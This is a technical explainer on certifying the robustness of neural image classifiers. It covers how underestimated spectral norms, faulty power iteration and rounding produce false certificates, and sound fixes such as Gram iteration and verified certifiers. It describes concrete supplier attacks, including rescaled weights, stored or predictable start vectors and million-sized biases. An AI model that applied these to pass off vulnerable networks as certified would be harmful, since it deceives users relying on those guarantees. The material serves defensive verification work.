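The certifier reported a VRA of 98.42% at radius 1.58, certifying all but three of the images that the network classified correctly. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so at least 86.8% of the certificates were false. The network had already misclassified at most 155 of these images, so its accuracy under attack was at most about 13%.

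A user who knew the field would have been suspicious, because the best legitimate VRA listed for GloRo at this radius is 62.8%. A standard attack would also have exposed the network immediately. But a supplier could aim for a plausible VRA instead, which would leave fewer false certificates for an attack to find. Rescaling by factors other than 2 gives finer control over the estimate, and the estimate of the toy network's norm was only 6% too low.

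Tobler and colleagues add that a supplier who chooses only the initial weights can cause false certificates even if someone else then trains the network for robustness. Their evidence for this is weaker because it comes from the toy network, which they trained on two examples selected so that the weights would not change. Training on real data would normally change the weights, and they do not report trying this attack on MNIST.

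### A fault in the code

The MNIST result proves that a supplier could defeat this particular program, but it doesn't show how badly correct power iteration can underestimate a norm. In a layer with one weight, the correct method gives the exact norm from any start vector before its first step, so the added constant causes the entire 6% error in the toy network.

The two errors also need different remedies. A programmer can repair the code by dividing by the true length and handling zero as a special case, or by scaling a small matrix up before the iteration and scaling the result back down. The repaired program would still approach the norm from below. Choosing a smaller constant is not a repair, as Tobler and colleagues point out that the problem doesn't depend on the value. With 10⁻¹² in place of 10⁻⁹, the threshold for the norm falls to one in a million, and the supplier has to halve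 the weights about five more times. (A separate fault, due to rounding, made GloRo's code compute a bound of exactly 0 for some networks with even smaller weights.)

Tobler and colleagues reported the bug to GloRo's developers, but it isn't clear whether the developers have fixed it. *gloro*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's guide to release 1.1.1, mentions neither the bug nor a fix, though that release may be older than the report. OpenTrain, a site that indexes research code, dates the last change to GloRo's repository to 7 August 2025 but doesn't describe it. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for any network whose safety or security matters.

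### Start vectors that the supplier can set

Nobody appears to have published an attack that exploits underestimates from correctly implemented power iteration. The attacks below are inferred from the formulas in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them on a real certifier.

The supplier wants a network that strongly stretches some direction, in a way that affects the margins, while power iteration misses that direction. This is easiest if the supplier can set the start vector, which is possible in some software because the vector is stored with the model.

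One example is the spectral normalisation routine in the machine-learning library PyTorch. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.spectral_norm*, the routine saves its vectors u and v alongside the weights. During training, it runs one step of power iteration per use by default. In evaluation mode, it runs none and divides the weights by uᵀWv, using the stored vectors. A supplier could edit these vectors before publishing the model.

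The supplier could set W = diag(300, 1) and both stored vectors to (0, 1). The estimate is then 1, so the routine leaves W unchanged, and the layer that should have norm 1 has norm 300. If the margin is the first output coordinate, the input (0.3, 0) has a margin of 90. A certifier that assumed a norm of 1 would certify it at radius 90, although the boundary is 0.3 away. Resuming the iteration would not help, because the first coordinate of the vector is exactly zero and stays zero. The supplier could do the same in a bigger network by building a layer from two blocks that don't interact and storing a vector that is zero on the block with the larger norm.

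PyTorch provides this routine for training image generators and now includes a newer version. The danger comes from reusing such a routine to compute robustness certificates.

By default, GloRo's software runs its stored vectors to convergence at the end of training, and Leino and colleagues tell users to refresh them before certifying. The software can also freeze a model, storing the Lipschitz constant as a fixed number instead of computing it from the weights. A user who accepted a frozen model from a supplier would be relying on the supplier's figure, which the supplier could falsify without exploiting power iteration.

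### Start vectors that the supplier can predict

A supplier who can't set the start vector may still be able to predict it. Optax, an optimisation library, includes a power iteration function that draws a random start vector. Unless the user provides a random key, the function uses seed 0, which produces the same vector every time for a matrix of a given size. The supplier can therefore generate the same vector and design the weights around it.

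Someone who chooses the weights can use the construction described earlier, which adds to W a term that doesn't change the result of any of the program's multiplications. In exact arithmetic, the term's norm can be any size without affecting the estimate.

A supplier could also start with an honestly trained network and reorder its neurons. If the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next are reordered in the same way, the network still computes the same function. This also reorders the entries of the next matrix's top singular direction, but the predictable start vector stays the same, so the overlap between the two depends on the ordering. Even 20 neurons have more than two billion billion orderings, and some will almost certainly bring the overlap very close to zero. The method fails only on the first layer, because the order of the pixels is fixed.

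If the vector has no component along the top direction, rounding usually introduces a small one, here around 10⁻⁸ in single precision. This component grows as large as the rest of the vector in about 13 steps if σ1 is twice σ2, about 97 if σ1 is 10% larger than σ2, and about 930 if it is 1% larger.

The supplier therefore has to match the gap to the number of steps. A direction that W stretches enormously gives the largest false radius if power iteration misses it, but power iteration also finds it in the fewest steps. O'Leary and colleagues' equation for the largest possible error gives the largest underestimate the supplier can cause in one layer. The table compares an overlap of 10⁻⁸ with one of about 1/256, which is typical of a random start in 65,536 dimensions. Each entry assumes the singular values that maximize the error for that number of steps.

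| Steps | Largest shortfall in the norm, overlap 10⁻⁸ | Largest shortfall in the norm, overlap 1/256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.7% | 79% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% |
| 10 | 54% | 18% |
| 100 | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Some software for certifiable networks uses few power iteration steps. In an older version of deel-lip, a library for networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, a function in the *deel.lip.normalizers module* takes three steps by default, starting from a vector that the caller provides. A later version replaced the fixed count with a tolerance of 0.001.

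When a supplier chooses the weights, stopping at a tolerance can be worse than running a fixed number of steps. Optax's function allows 100 steps by default but stops early once its estimate of the relative error falls below one in a million. Suppose W stretches every direction equally except one, which it stretches ten times as much, and the start vector's overlap with that direction is 10⁻⁸. The first step changes the squared estimate by only about one part in ten billion, so the program would stop almost at once and accept a norm that is 90% too low. With about four steps, that direction would have dominated the vector.

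With a fixed 100 steps, the supplier can hide less of the norm in each layer, but can do so in every layer. If eight layers each have the worst shortfall of 7.8%, the certified radius is 1.9 times the correct one, and with 27 such layers it is 8.8 times. The number of certificates this makes false depends on the slack in the product bound, which the supplier can also reduce, for example by making consecutive layers stretch the same direction most. Nobody has shown that a network can satisfy all these conditions in many layers and still classify images well.

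### Why a fresh random start limits the damage

The user can remove most of the supplier's advantage by drawing a new random start vector after downloading the weights. The supplier then has to choose the top singular direction without knowing the vector. A vector drawn uniformly from the sphere favours no direction, so a very small overlap is equally unlikely whichever direction the supplier picks. Reordering the neurons doesn't help the supplier, and blocks where a stored vector was zero no longer stay hidden. The draw must be unpredictable, which rules out a random number generator with a published seed.

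In 65,536 dimensions, a typical random start finds a direction stretched twice as much as all the others in about four steps instead of 13. For 100 steps, the probability bound given earlier limits the shortfall in one norm to about 6% with 99% probability, whatever matrix the supplier has built. The user can also draw several starting vectors and keep the largest estimate, while the supplier gets only one attempt.

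The supplier can still cheat to some extent by building the worst-case matrices from *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?*, which are hard even for a typical random start. But the supplier has to guess the number of steps in advance. The worst matrix for 100 steps has other singular values about 2% below the largest, and power iteration would estimate its norm almost exactly in 1,000 steps.

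In a layer with small enough weights, GloRo's faulty rescaling shrinks every vector to zero, so using a fresh start vector would not have protected against the bug.

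## How can the spectral norm be bounded from above?

Two upper bounds on the spectral norm need no iteration. The first is the Frobenius norm, ‖W‖F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest singular value.

The second bound is √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞), where ‖W‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column and ‖W‖∞ is the largest in any row. If v is the direction that W stretches most, scaled so that its largest entry has absolute value 1, then no entry of Wv can exceed ‖W‖∞ in absolute value, and no entry of WᵀWv can exceed ‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞. Since WᵀWv is σ1² times v, its largest entry has absolute value σ1², so σ1² is at most ‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞.

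For diag(2, 1), the first bound is √5, or about 2.236, and the second is exactly 2. The bounds are looser for larger matrices. Murray found that they were 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer of his networks. Multiplied over the layers, these errors made the product between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ times too large, which is too loose for a useful certificate. The Frobenius norm is least accurate when a matrix stretches all directions equally. It is then too large by a factor of the square root of the width, or about 11 for a layer of 128 neurons. Training for a tight product bound pushes layers towards this case.

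### Gram iteration

In 2023 Delattre and colleagues introduced a way to tighten the Frobenius norm without losing the guarantee. They named it Gram iteration, after the Gram matrix of A, which is AᵀA. It works as follows:

1. Start with A₀ = W.
2. Replace the current matrix A with AᵀA. Do this t times to get Aₜ.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of Aₜ and take its square root t times.

The proof that the result is never too small uses two facts. The singular values of AᵀA are the squares of those of A, so the spectral norm of Aₜ is σ1 raised to the power 2^t. And the Frobenius norm of any matrix is at least its spectral norm. Together they give

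σ1^(2^t) ≤ ‖Aₜ‖F, and so σ1 ≤ ‖Aₜ‖F^(1/2^t).

The bound holds after any number of steps, so stopping early makes it looser but never unsound. Stopping once the value has settled is therefore safe here, although it can give a badly wrong estimate with power iteration.

Written in terms of the singular values of W, the bound after t steps is

(σ1^(2^(t+1)) + σ2^(2^(t+1)) + … )^(1/2^(t+1)).

As the exponent grows, the largest term dominates the sum. For diag(2, 1), the bounds after zero, one and two steps are √5 ≈ 2.236, 17^(1/4) ≈ 2.031 and 257^(1/8) ≈ 2.001. After three steps the bound is about 2.000002.

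The formula also limits how loose the bound can be. If W has d singular values, none of them exceeds σ1, so the sum is at most d · σ1^(2^(t+1)). The bound is therefore at most

d^(1/2^(t+1)) · σ1.

This factor does not depend on the gap between singular values, and the method uses no start vector. The next table gives the worst case for d = 65,536.

| Gram steps | Largest excess in one norm | Largest excess in the product of 27 norms |
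| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2.2% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.54% | 16% |
| 12 | 0.14% | 3.7% |
| 14 | 0.034% | 0.92% |
| 16 | 0.0085% | 0.23% |

The worst case for Gram iteration is a matrix whose singular values are all equal, on which power iteration is exact from any start vector. Conversely, Gram iteration converges quickly on the matrix that is hard for power iteration, with one eigenvalue of WᵀW at 1 and 65,535 at 0.9. Its bound is 3.5% too high after six steps, 0.03% after seven, and less than a billionth after eight, while power iteration is still 3.2% too low after 50 steps.

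Gram iteration is this fast because each step doubles the exponent, whereas a power iteration step adds one. After 12 steps, Aₜ is the 2,048th power of WᵀW. Its columns are what 2,048 steps of power iteration, without rescaling, would produce from each coordinate vector, and its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squared lengths. Gram iteration therefore in effect runs power iteration from every coordinate vector at once. At least one coordinate vector has an overlap of 1/√d or more with the top direction, whatever weights a supplier chooses.

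If σ1 is larger than σ2, the relative error eventually shrinks almost quadratically, so each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. If the two are equal, Delattre and colleagues proved that the error only halves at each step. A follow-up, *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, claims quadratic convergence for every matrix, but the identity matrix is a counterexample, since its error also only halves. The upper bound doesn't depend on that claim.

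The entries of Aₜ grow or shrink enormously as t increases. For diag(2, 1), the tenth iterate contains 2¹⁰²⁴, which is too large for double precision. Programs therefore divide each iterate by its Frobenius norm, record the factor, and undo the division at the end. If they don't fully undo it, the result may no longer be an upper bound.

### Matrix products and matrix-vector products

For a square matrix of width n, a power iteration step takes about 2n² multiplications. A Gram step multiplies two whole matrices, which takes n³ multiplications. For a layer of 512 neurons, one Gram step takes as many multiplications as 256 power iteration steps, and 12 Gram steps take as many as about 3,000.

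Graphics cards are so good at multiplying matrices that the comparison often comes out the other way in practice. Delattre and colleagues timed both methods on 100 random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, using a full singular value decomposition as the reference:

| Method | Average error | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power iteration, 10 steps | 3.3% too low | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration, 100 steps | 0.14% too low | 10 ms |
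| Power iteration, 1,000 steps | 0.0002% too low | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 steps | 0.0007% too high | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration, 12 steps | below 10⁻⁹% too high | 2.1 ms |
| Full decomposition | reference | 1,470 ms |

Power iteration took 5,000 steps on some of these matrices to match the reference to the last digit, while Gram iteration never took more than 15.

Their timings for larger matrices are less believable. They report 0.004 seconds for ten Gram steps on a matrix with 50,000 rows and columns. Those steps involve more than 10¹⁵ multiplications, and doing them in 0.004 seconds would require a card thousands of times faster than the one they used. The program probably stopped its clock before the card had finished.

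Gram iteration also has to store the matrix, while power iteration only needs to apply the layer. A dense 65,536 × 65,536 matrix takes up about 17 gigabytes in single precision, and each Gram step on it takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. Gram iteration is practical for convolutional layers of that size only because it can use their special structure.

### Two implementations with proofs

Gram iteration in ordinary floating-point arithmetic could still return a number slightly below the true norm because of rounding errors. Two certifiers rule out such an underestimate.

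Tobler and colleagues wrote theirs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks by computer that the code meets a specification written alongside it. Their program computes with exact fractions, so nothing rounds by accident. But each Gram step roughly doubles the number of digits in every entry, and 12 steps would multiply it by about 4,000. The program therefore divides each iterate by an upper bound r on its Frobenius norm and cuts every entry to 16 decimal places. It also computes e, an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of what it cut off. The spectral norm before the cut is at most the norm after it plus e. At the end, the program works backwards through the steps, starting from the Frobenius norm s of the last iterate and replacing s at each step with

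√(r · (s + e)).

The square roots must not come out too small either. The program uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess g for √x with (g + x/g)/2. The new guess exceeds √x by (g − √x)²/(2g), which is never negative, so the program can stop after any step and still have an upper bound. It stops when a step improves the guess by 10⁻¹¹ or less, a threshold far too coarse for extremely small weights. On a toy network with a true Lipschitz constant of about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸, GloRo's code computed 0, while the verified certifier returned 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is a valid upper bound but some 10²⁶ times too large.

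Exact fractions are slow, and they are the main reason why the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours on a laptop.

Murray replaced the exact matrix products with double-precision ones and bounded their rounding error. Each entry of AᵀA is a sum of p products, where p is the number of rows of A, and standard error analysis limits its rounding error to roughly p × 10⁻¹⁶ times the sum of the products' absolute values. The program adds up these limits over the whole matrix, includes the error from rounding the rescaled matrix back to double precision, and carries the total backwards as Tobler and colleagues do. It calculates these error bounds in exact fractions. If any product overflows, the program does not certify.

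He also saved time by using WWᵀ in place of WᵀW when the former is smaller, since W and its transpose have the same spectral norm. For the first CIFAR-10 matrix, this means working with a 512 × 512 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one, and each later product takes 216 times fewer multiplications. The CIFAR-10 network now took 19.5 seconds, about 3,500 times faster than before, though on a newer laptop. The bounds for each layer agreed with the exact-fraction ones to within 3.5 parts in 10¹¹.

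The two proofs cover different things:

| | Tobler and colleagues | Murray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic in the matrix products | Exact fractions | Double precision, with bounds on rounding |
| Time for MNIST | 17 minutes | 5.5 seconds |
| Time for CIFAR-10 | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |
| What a computer checked | The program itself | The algorithm and its error bounds |
| What it did not check | Some textbook facts, assumed as axioms | The same kind of facts, and the Python program |

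Tobler and colleagues assumed the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts in the proof of Gram iteration. They did not have to assume or prove that the bound converges, because convergence affects only how tight the bound is. Murray wrote his proofs in the proof assistant Rocq and assumed that a spectral norm exists with nine standard properties, such as the triangle inequality. None of these assumptions is in doubt.

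The Python program is a bigger gap, because an error in its roughly 2,000 lines could produce a false bound even though the algorithm is right. Murray checked that its version of the real-arithmetic certifier reproduces the verified certifier's outputs exactly on three networks, and says he audited the rest carefully. His proof also assumes that the processor rounds in the standard way and that the multiplication routine forms each entry as an ordinary sum of products. A cautious user could run the slow program once on the final weights.

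Murray's running times grew about fourfold with each doubling of the network's width, from 2.8 seconds at 128 neurons per layer to 192 seconds at 1,024. Each doubling requires eight times as many multiplications in the matrix products, so the exact bookkeeping probably takes most of the time at these widths.

### Singular value decomposition

A full singular value decomposition writes W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. Standard routines are accurate almost to the last digit, but the largest value they return can be slightly too low. A program can fix this by checking the output. Let s be the largest computed singular value, and let E be the difference between W and the product of the three computed matrices. Then

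σ1(W) ≤ ‖U‖ · s · ‖V‖ + ‖E‖F.

Rounding may leave U slightly away from orthogonal, but ‖U‖² is at most 1 + ‖UᵀU − I‖F, and the corresponding bound holds for V. If the program rounds every quantity on the right upwards, the bound is valid even if the decomposition routine has a bug. *Verified bounds for singular values, in particular for the spectral norm* (2010) mentions another use for such bounds, in computing rigorous error bounds for solutions of differential equations.

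Testing a proposed bound takes less computation than finding every singular value. A number s is at least σ1 exactly when s²I − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. A Cholesky factorisation, which tries to write a matrix as LLᵀ with L triangular, can confirm this, with an allowance for rounding. So a program could take a power iteration estimate, add 0.1%, and rely on the test for the guarantee. If power iteration wrongly returned 1 for diag(2, 1), the test of 1.001 would fail, because 1.002 − 4 is negative. If it returned the correct value of 2, the test of 2.002 would pass.

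### Convolutions

Some convolutional layers use circular padding, which joins the image's left edge to its right edge and its top to its bottom. A Fourier transform splits such a layer into small matrices, one for each frequency, with a row per output channel and a column per input channel. The layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on all of them in parallel.

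A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has a matrix with 65,536 rows, which splits into 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64. One Gram step on all of these takes about a million times fewer multiplications than one on the full matrix. The bound is also tighter, because the worst-case factor depends on 64 instead of 65,536. After 12 steps, the bound exceeds the spectral norm by at most 0.05%.

Delattre and colleagues compared several methods on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. One was the four-norm method by Singla and colleagues, with 50 steps of power iteration for each norm. For one layer it returned 2.03, although the correct value was 2.05. The four-norm formula is exact for that layer because its kernel is 1 × 1, so power iteration caused the entire 1% shortfall.

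Small errors in sound bounds also compound in deeper networks. For the 152-layer ResNet-152, the Gram bound on the whole network took 0.26 seconds and was 1.9 times the reference, which was the product of 100-step power iteration estimates. Decomposing every small matrix gave the same ratio but took 725 seconds. The method by Singla and colleagues averaged about 84,000 times the reference, and a formula based on Toeplitz matrices gave more than 10⁹⁶ times the reference. The factor of 1.9 arises partly because the reference is too low and partly because the bound assumes circular padding, which this network doesn't use.

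Most networks use zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros. We can extend the circular bound to this case by enlarging the image with a strip of zeros just wide enough that the kernel never reaches from one edge of the original image to the opposite one. For a 3 × 3 kernel, one extra row and one extra column are enough. Circular convolution on the enlarged image, followed by cropping, then gives the same result as the zero-padded layer. Adding zeros doesn't change the length of a vector, and cropping can't increase it, so the norm of the circular layer on the enlarged image is an upper bound on the norm of the zero-padded layer.

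*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* uses two other methods. One runs Gram iteration on the kernel itself, convolving it with itself at each step and adding up absolute values at the end. The kernel grows from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, then 9 × 9, and reaches 129 × 129 after six steps. The resulting bound depends only on the kernel, so it holds for images of any size but is a little high for any particular size. In tests on random layers small enough for the full matrix to fit in memory, this method was the most accurate of those compared, while 100 steps of power iteration gave values that were too low.

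The other route computes the circular bound on a grid of n × n frequencies and multiplies it by a correction factor,

(1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t), with α = 2^t · ⌊k/2⌋/n,

where k is the width of the kernel and t − 1 is the number of Gram steps. The proof loses a factor of 2 in α, and the correction can be too small. Take the 3 × 3 kernel with 1 in two opposite corners, −1 in the other two and zeros elsewhere. Its norm on a 12 × 12 circular image is 4. The paper has a theorem for bounding such a norm from a smaller grid, and with a 6 × 6 grid and t = 1 it gives 3 · √1.5, or about 3.67. Doubling α raises this to about 5.2, which is valid. The theorem for zero padding relies on the same step, so its proof needs the same repair.

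### Layers built to have norm at most 1

A network can avoid bounding norms after training if its layers cannot exceed 1 in the first place. Brau and colleagues list the main designs. Some of them depend on an estimated norm and some do not:

| Design | How it limits the norm | Needs an estimated norm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral normalisation | Divides W by its norm | Yes, usually from power iteration |
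| CPL | Divides a residual correction by the squared norm | Yes, usually from power iteration |
| AOL and SLL | Rescale W using sums of entries of WᵀW | No |
| Cayley and Sandwich | Build orthogonal matrices with a matrix inverse | No |
| SOC | Builds an orthogonal layer from a matrix exponential | No, but cuts off an infinite series |
| BCOP | Makes matrices orthogonal by repeated correction | Only to rescale the starting matrix |
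| LipNeXt | Keeps the weights orthogonal during training | No |

CPL is the residual layer whose Lipschitz constant reacts about four times as strongly as the norm estimate to a small error.

AOL, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz, is the simplest of the designs that need no estimate. Let Dᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. The layer divides column i of W by √Dᵢ. To see that this is enough, expand the squared length of Wv as a sum over pairs of coordinates and use the fact that 2|vᵢvⱼ| ≤ vᵢ² + vⱼ²:

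‖Wv‖² ≤ D₁v₁² + D₂v₂² + … + Dₙvₙ².

Dividing the columns by √Dᵢ turns the right-hand side into the squared length of the input, so the new matrix can't lengthen any vector.

However, AOL may shrink a matrix too much. For example, if the columns of W are three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart, then every Dᵢ is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, and the rescaled matrix has a norm of only 0.87. The follow-up paper by Delattre and colleagues introduces a tighter method, spectral rescaling, which takes the sums over a later Gram iterate. In the same example, one more Gram step raises the norm to 0.93, and another raises it to 0.96, but no number of steps can raise it above 1. Replacing AOL's rescaling with spectral rescaling in an SLL network raised the VRA on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 63.7% to 64.6%.

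BCOP is also fairly safe, because its correction step can undo an underestimate of the norm. The step replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, and repeating it brings s towards 1 if s starts between 0 and √3. Before the first step, the program uses an estimate of the matrix's norm to rescale the matrix so that its norm is at most 1. If the estimate were only half the true norm, the rescaled matrix would have a norm of 2. A layer with spectral normalisation would keep that norm, but BCOP's correction step maps every s from 0 to 2 to a value between −1 and 1, so a single step would bring the norm down to at most 1.

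### Adding a safety margin to power iteration

For dense layers with up to a few thousand neurons, Gram iteration takes seconds or minutes, so there is little reason to accept a weaker guarantee. If a layer is too large for that, or is available only as a program that multiplies vectors by its matrix, the final bound can allow for the estimation error of power iteration, as *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* suggests. Prach's error limit for random starts shows how large this allowance must be.

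For d = 65,536 and 1,000 steps, the eigenvalue error is at most 2.1%, as given earlier, except with a probability of at most one in a million. The norm estimate is then at most about 1.05% too low, so multiplying it by 1.011 gives an upper bound. Over 27 layers these margins multiply to 1.33, which can make the certified radii 25% smaller than exact norms would give. With 10,000 steps per layer, they are less than 3% smaller. Extra steps are more useful in one long run than in restarts. For the same failure probability, three runs of 1,000 steps guarantee an eigenvalue error of at most 1.2%, while one run of 3,000 steps guarantees at most 0.7%.

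The guarantee requires a fresh random start vector that the weights can't depend on. Its failure probability applies to the draw, not to each certificate. If a user draws one vector per layer and certifies a million images, most likely every norm bound is valid, but if one bound is too low, it affects the certificates for all the images.

A fixed margin has to cover the worst matrix. One can do better by using what the iteration has revealed about W. Let L be the length of (WᵀW)^k v without rescaling, which a program can recover from its scaling factors. The component of that vector along the top direction has length |t₁| · σ1^(2k), where t₁ is the overlap, and a component can't be longer than the whole vector. Therefore

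σ1 ≤ (L/|t₁|)^(1/(2k)).

The overlap t₁ is unknown, but it is unlikely to be small when the start vector is random. In the plane, a random direction has an overlap below 0.05 only 3.2% of the time. For diag(2, 1) and the start vector (0.1, 0.995), L is 6.48 after three steps. Assuming an overlap of at least 0.05 then gives an upper bound of 2.25. The power iteration estimate after the same three steps is 1.98, which is below the true norm of 2.

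The Lanczos algorithm allows a much sharper version of this argument. *Computing probabilistic bounds for extreme eigenvalues of symmetric matrices* (van Dorsselaer, Hochstenbach and van der Vorst, 1999) used it for eigenvalues, and *Probabilistic Upper Bounds for the Matrix Two-Norm* (Hochstenbach, 2013) developed it for the spectral norm. The bound replaces the power λ^k with the polynomials that Lanczos builds as it runs. These adapt to the matrix and rise steeply beyond their largest zero, so a norm far above the Lanczos estimate would require an implausibly small overlap. The user chooses the failure probability, and the ordinary Lanczos value is a guaranteed lower bound.

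In *On the upper bounds for the matrix spectral norm*, Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025) propose Counterbalance, another estimator that uses only matrix-vector products. They report that it gives significantly tighter upper bounds than the power method on both synthetic and real matrices. It works best when the singular values fall off quickly, but training for a tight product bound tends to make them fall off more slowly.

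## Is a certificate safe once the spectral norms are bounded correctly?

With correct upper bounds on the norms, the certificate theorem applies, but Brau and colleagues state it for every real-valued input and for scores computed exactly. A computer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. The networks discussed below mostly run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, so rounding can change each result by up to about one part in 17 million.

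Rounding can cause false certificates. It can make the certifier's Lipschitz bound too small or its radius too large. It also changes the network's scores, so the function that the computer evaluates is slightly different from the one in the theorem. Using exact arithmetic in the certifier prevents the certifier's errors but doesn't remove the rounding in the network.

### Rounding in the certifier

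Tobler and colleagues found an extreme case in GloRo, using a network with one input and two outputs. Its weights are 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ and −1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, about the smallest size that single precision can store with full accuracy. The margin changes by 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸ per unit of input, but GloRo's code computed a Lipschitz bound of 0. With that bound, the required margin is 0 whatever the radius, so the code certified every output at every radius, even though the prediction changes when the input crosses zero.

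Power iteration plays no part in this failure, because the network has only a last layer, for which GloRo doesn't use it. The cause is probably that computing the length of a row difference means squaring its entries, and the square of 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸ is far below the smallest positive number in single precision, about 10⁻⁴⁵. If this is the cause, much larger weights would also trigger the failure. GloRo runs on TensorFlow, and Murray found that TensorFlow replaces single-precision results below about 10⁻³⁸ with zero, so row differences with entries below about 10⁻¹⁹ would also have a computed length of zero. A supplier could produce such row differences in an ordinary network by rescaling its layers, as in the MNIST attack.

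Most rounding errors affect only the last few digits, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that an attacker can exploit even these. The paper starts with linear classifiers, which predict one of two classes from the sign of w·x + b. The exact distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so a certificate based on this formula has no slack. The attack moves the input towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of perturbations that differ from the first only in their last digits.

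On random classifiers with up to 100 input coordinates, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 50%. That is roughly the highest rate possible, because rounding makes the radius too large only about half the time. This rate counts a change as a success if its computed length is within the radius, but rounding can make that length too small. When Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper bound on the length to be within the radius, the rate fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, the highest rates were 23% using the computed length and 0.16% using the upper bound. One of these false certificates had a radius of 333.6087764918925, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, and the change that disproved it had a computed length of 333.6087764918924.

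Subtracting a small constant from every radius would cover an error like this one, but no constant is always large enough. Jin and colleagues constructed a classifier whose computed radius is wrong by about 1,000. The radius is above 10¹⁶, so the relative error is tiny. Subtracting a fixed percentage isn't safe either, because w·x and b almost cancel close to the boundary, and the rounding error can be larger than what remains.

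Their remedy is interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number with an interval certain to contain it, and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation. It returns the lower end of the final interval as the radius. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. Tobler and colleagues instead protect the certifier's arithmetic by using exact fractions, and Murray does so with an error-tracked Gram iteration.

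Interval arithmetic cannot make power iteration sound. The theorem behind interval arithmetic assumes a method that would be sound in exact arithmetic, which power iteration is not. The computed interval is certain to contain ‖Wv‖, but the true norm can still lie above the interval.

### Rounding in the network

The proof of Tobler and colleagues' certifier assumes that the network computes with real numbers, a limitation they acknowledge. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already used rounding to obtain false certificates from a complete verifier, which is designed to certify every robust input. Complete verifiers have no slack, but a Lipschitz certifier usually has a lot, so it was possible that the slack would always absorb the rounding errors.

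Murray tested this on the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had trained. In his first search, he looked for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary where the exact certifier certified one input at a radius that included the other. He started from a test image, used an attack to cross the boundary, and narrowed in on the crossing point. He stopped after finding 30 pairs for each network and precision, and checked every pair in exact arithmetic.

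| Precision | Radii of the false certificates |
| --- | --- |
| Half (16-bit) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single (32-bit) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double (64-bit) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The slack from a loose bound can't offset rounding errors at these radii because it shrinks with the radius. The certifier allows the margin to fall by ε · Lij, so the slack can't be more than that. Rounding errors stay about the same size however small ε is, and close enough to a boundary they are larger than the slack.

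In a second search, Murray checked whether this happens at radii that people use, by attacking every certified test image at the standard radius. The attack allowed only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, and it found no false certificates on any of the three networks. A false certificate would require the rounding errors in the two margins to exceed the slack in the bound plus the amount by which the image passed the check. In single precision these errors are normally far too small for that, though a failed search doesn't prove that no false certificate exists.

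A supplier can make the rounding errors larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and a second bias to the output layer to cancel the effect on the scores. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz bound, which ignores biases, stays the same.

In single precision, however, numbers near one million are spaced 0.0625 apart. If a neuron's value is 0.3, adding a million gives 1,000,000.3125 after rounding, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125. The output layer adds 128 products of such large numbers, rounding as it goes, and its bias then removes the million but not the accumulated errors. The biases made the errors in the scores about a million times larger.

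The same attack at the standard radii now found false certificates on all three networks:

| Network | Bias added | Radius | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1 million | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search may have missed others. The MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. A user who looked at the biases would see that something was wrong.

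### Why a larger Lipschitz bound does not help

A certifier cannot cover these errors by multiplying its Lipschitz bound by a safety factor, because any Lipschitz bound allows almost no change in output between two almost identical inputs, and these can round in opposite directions.

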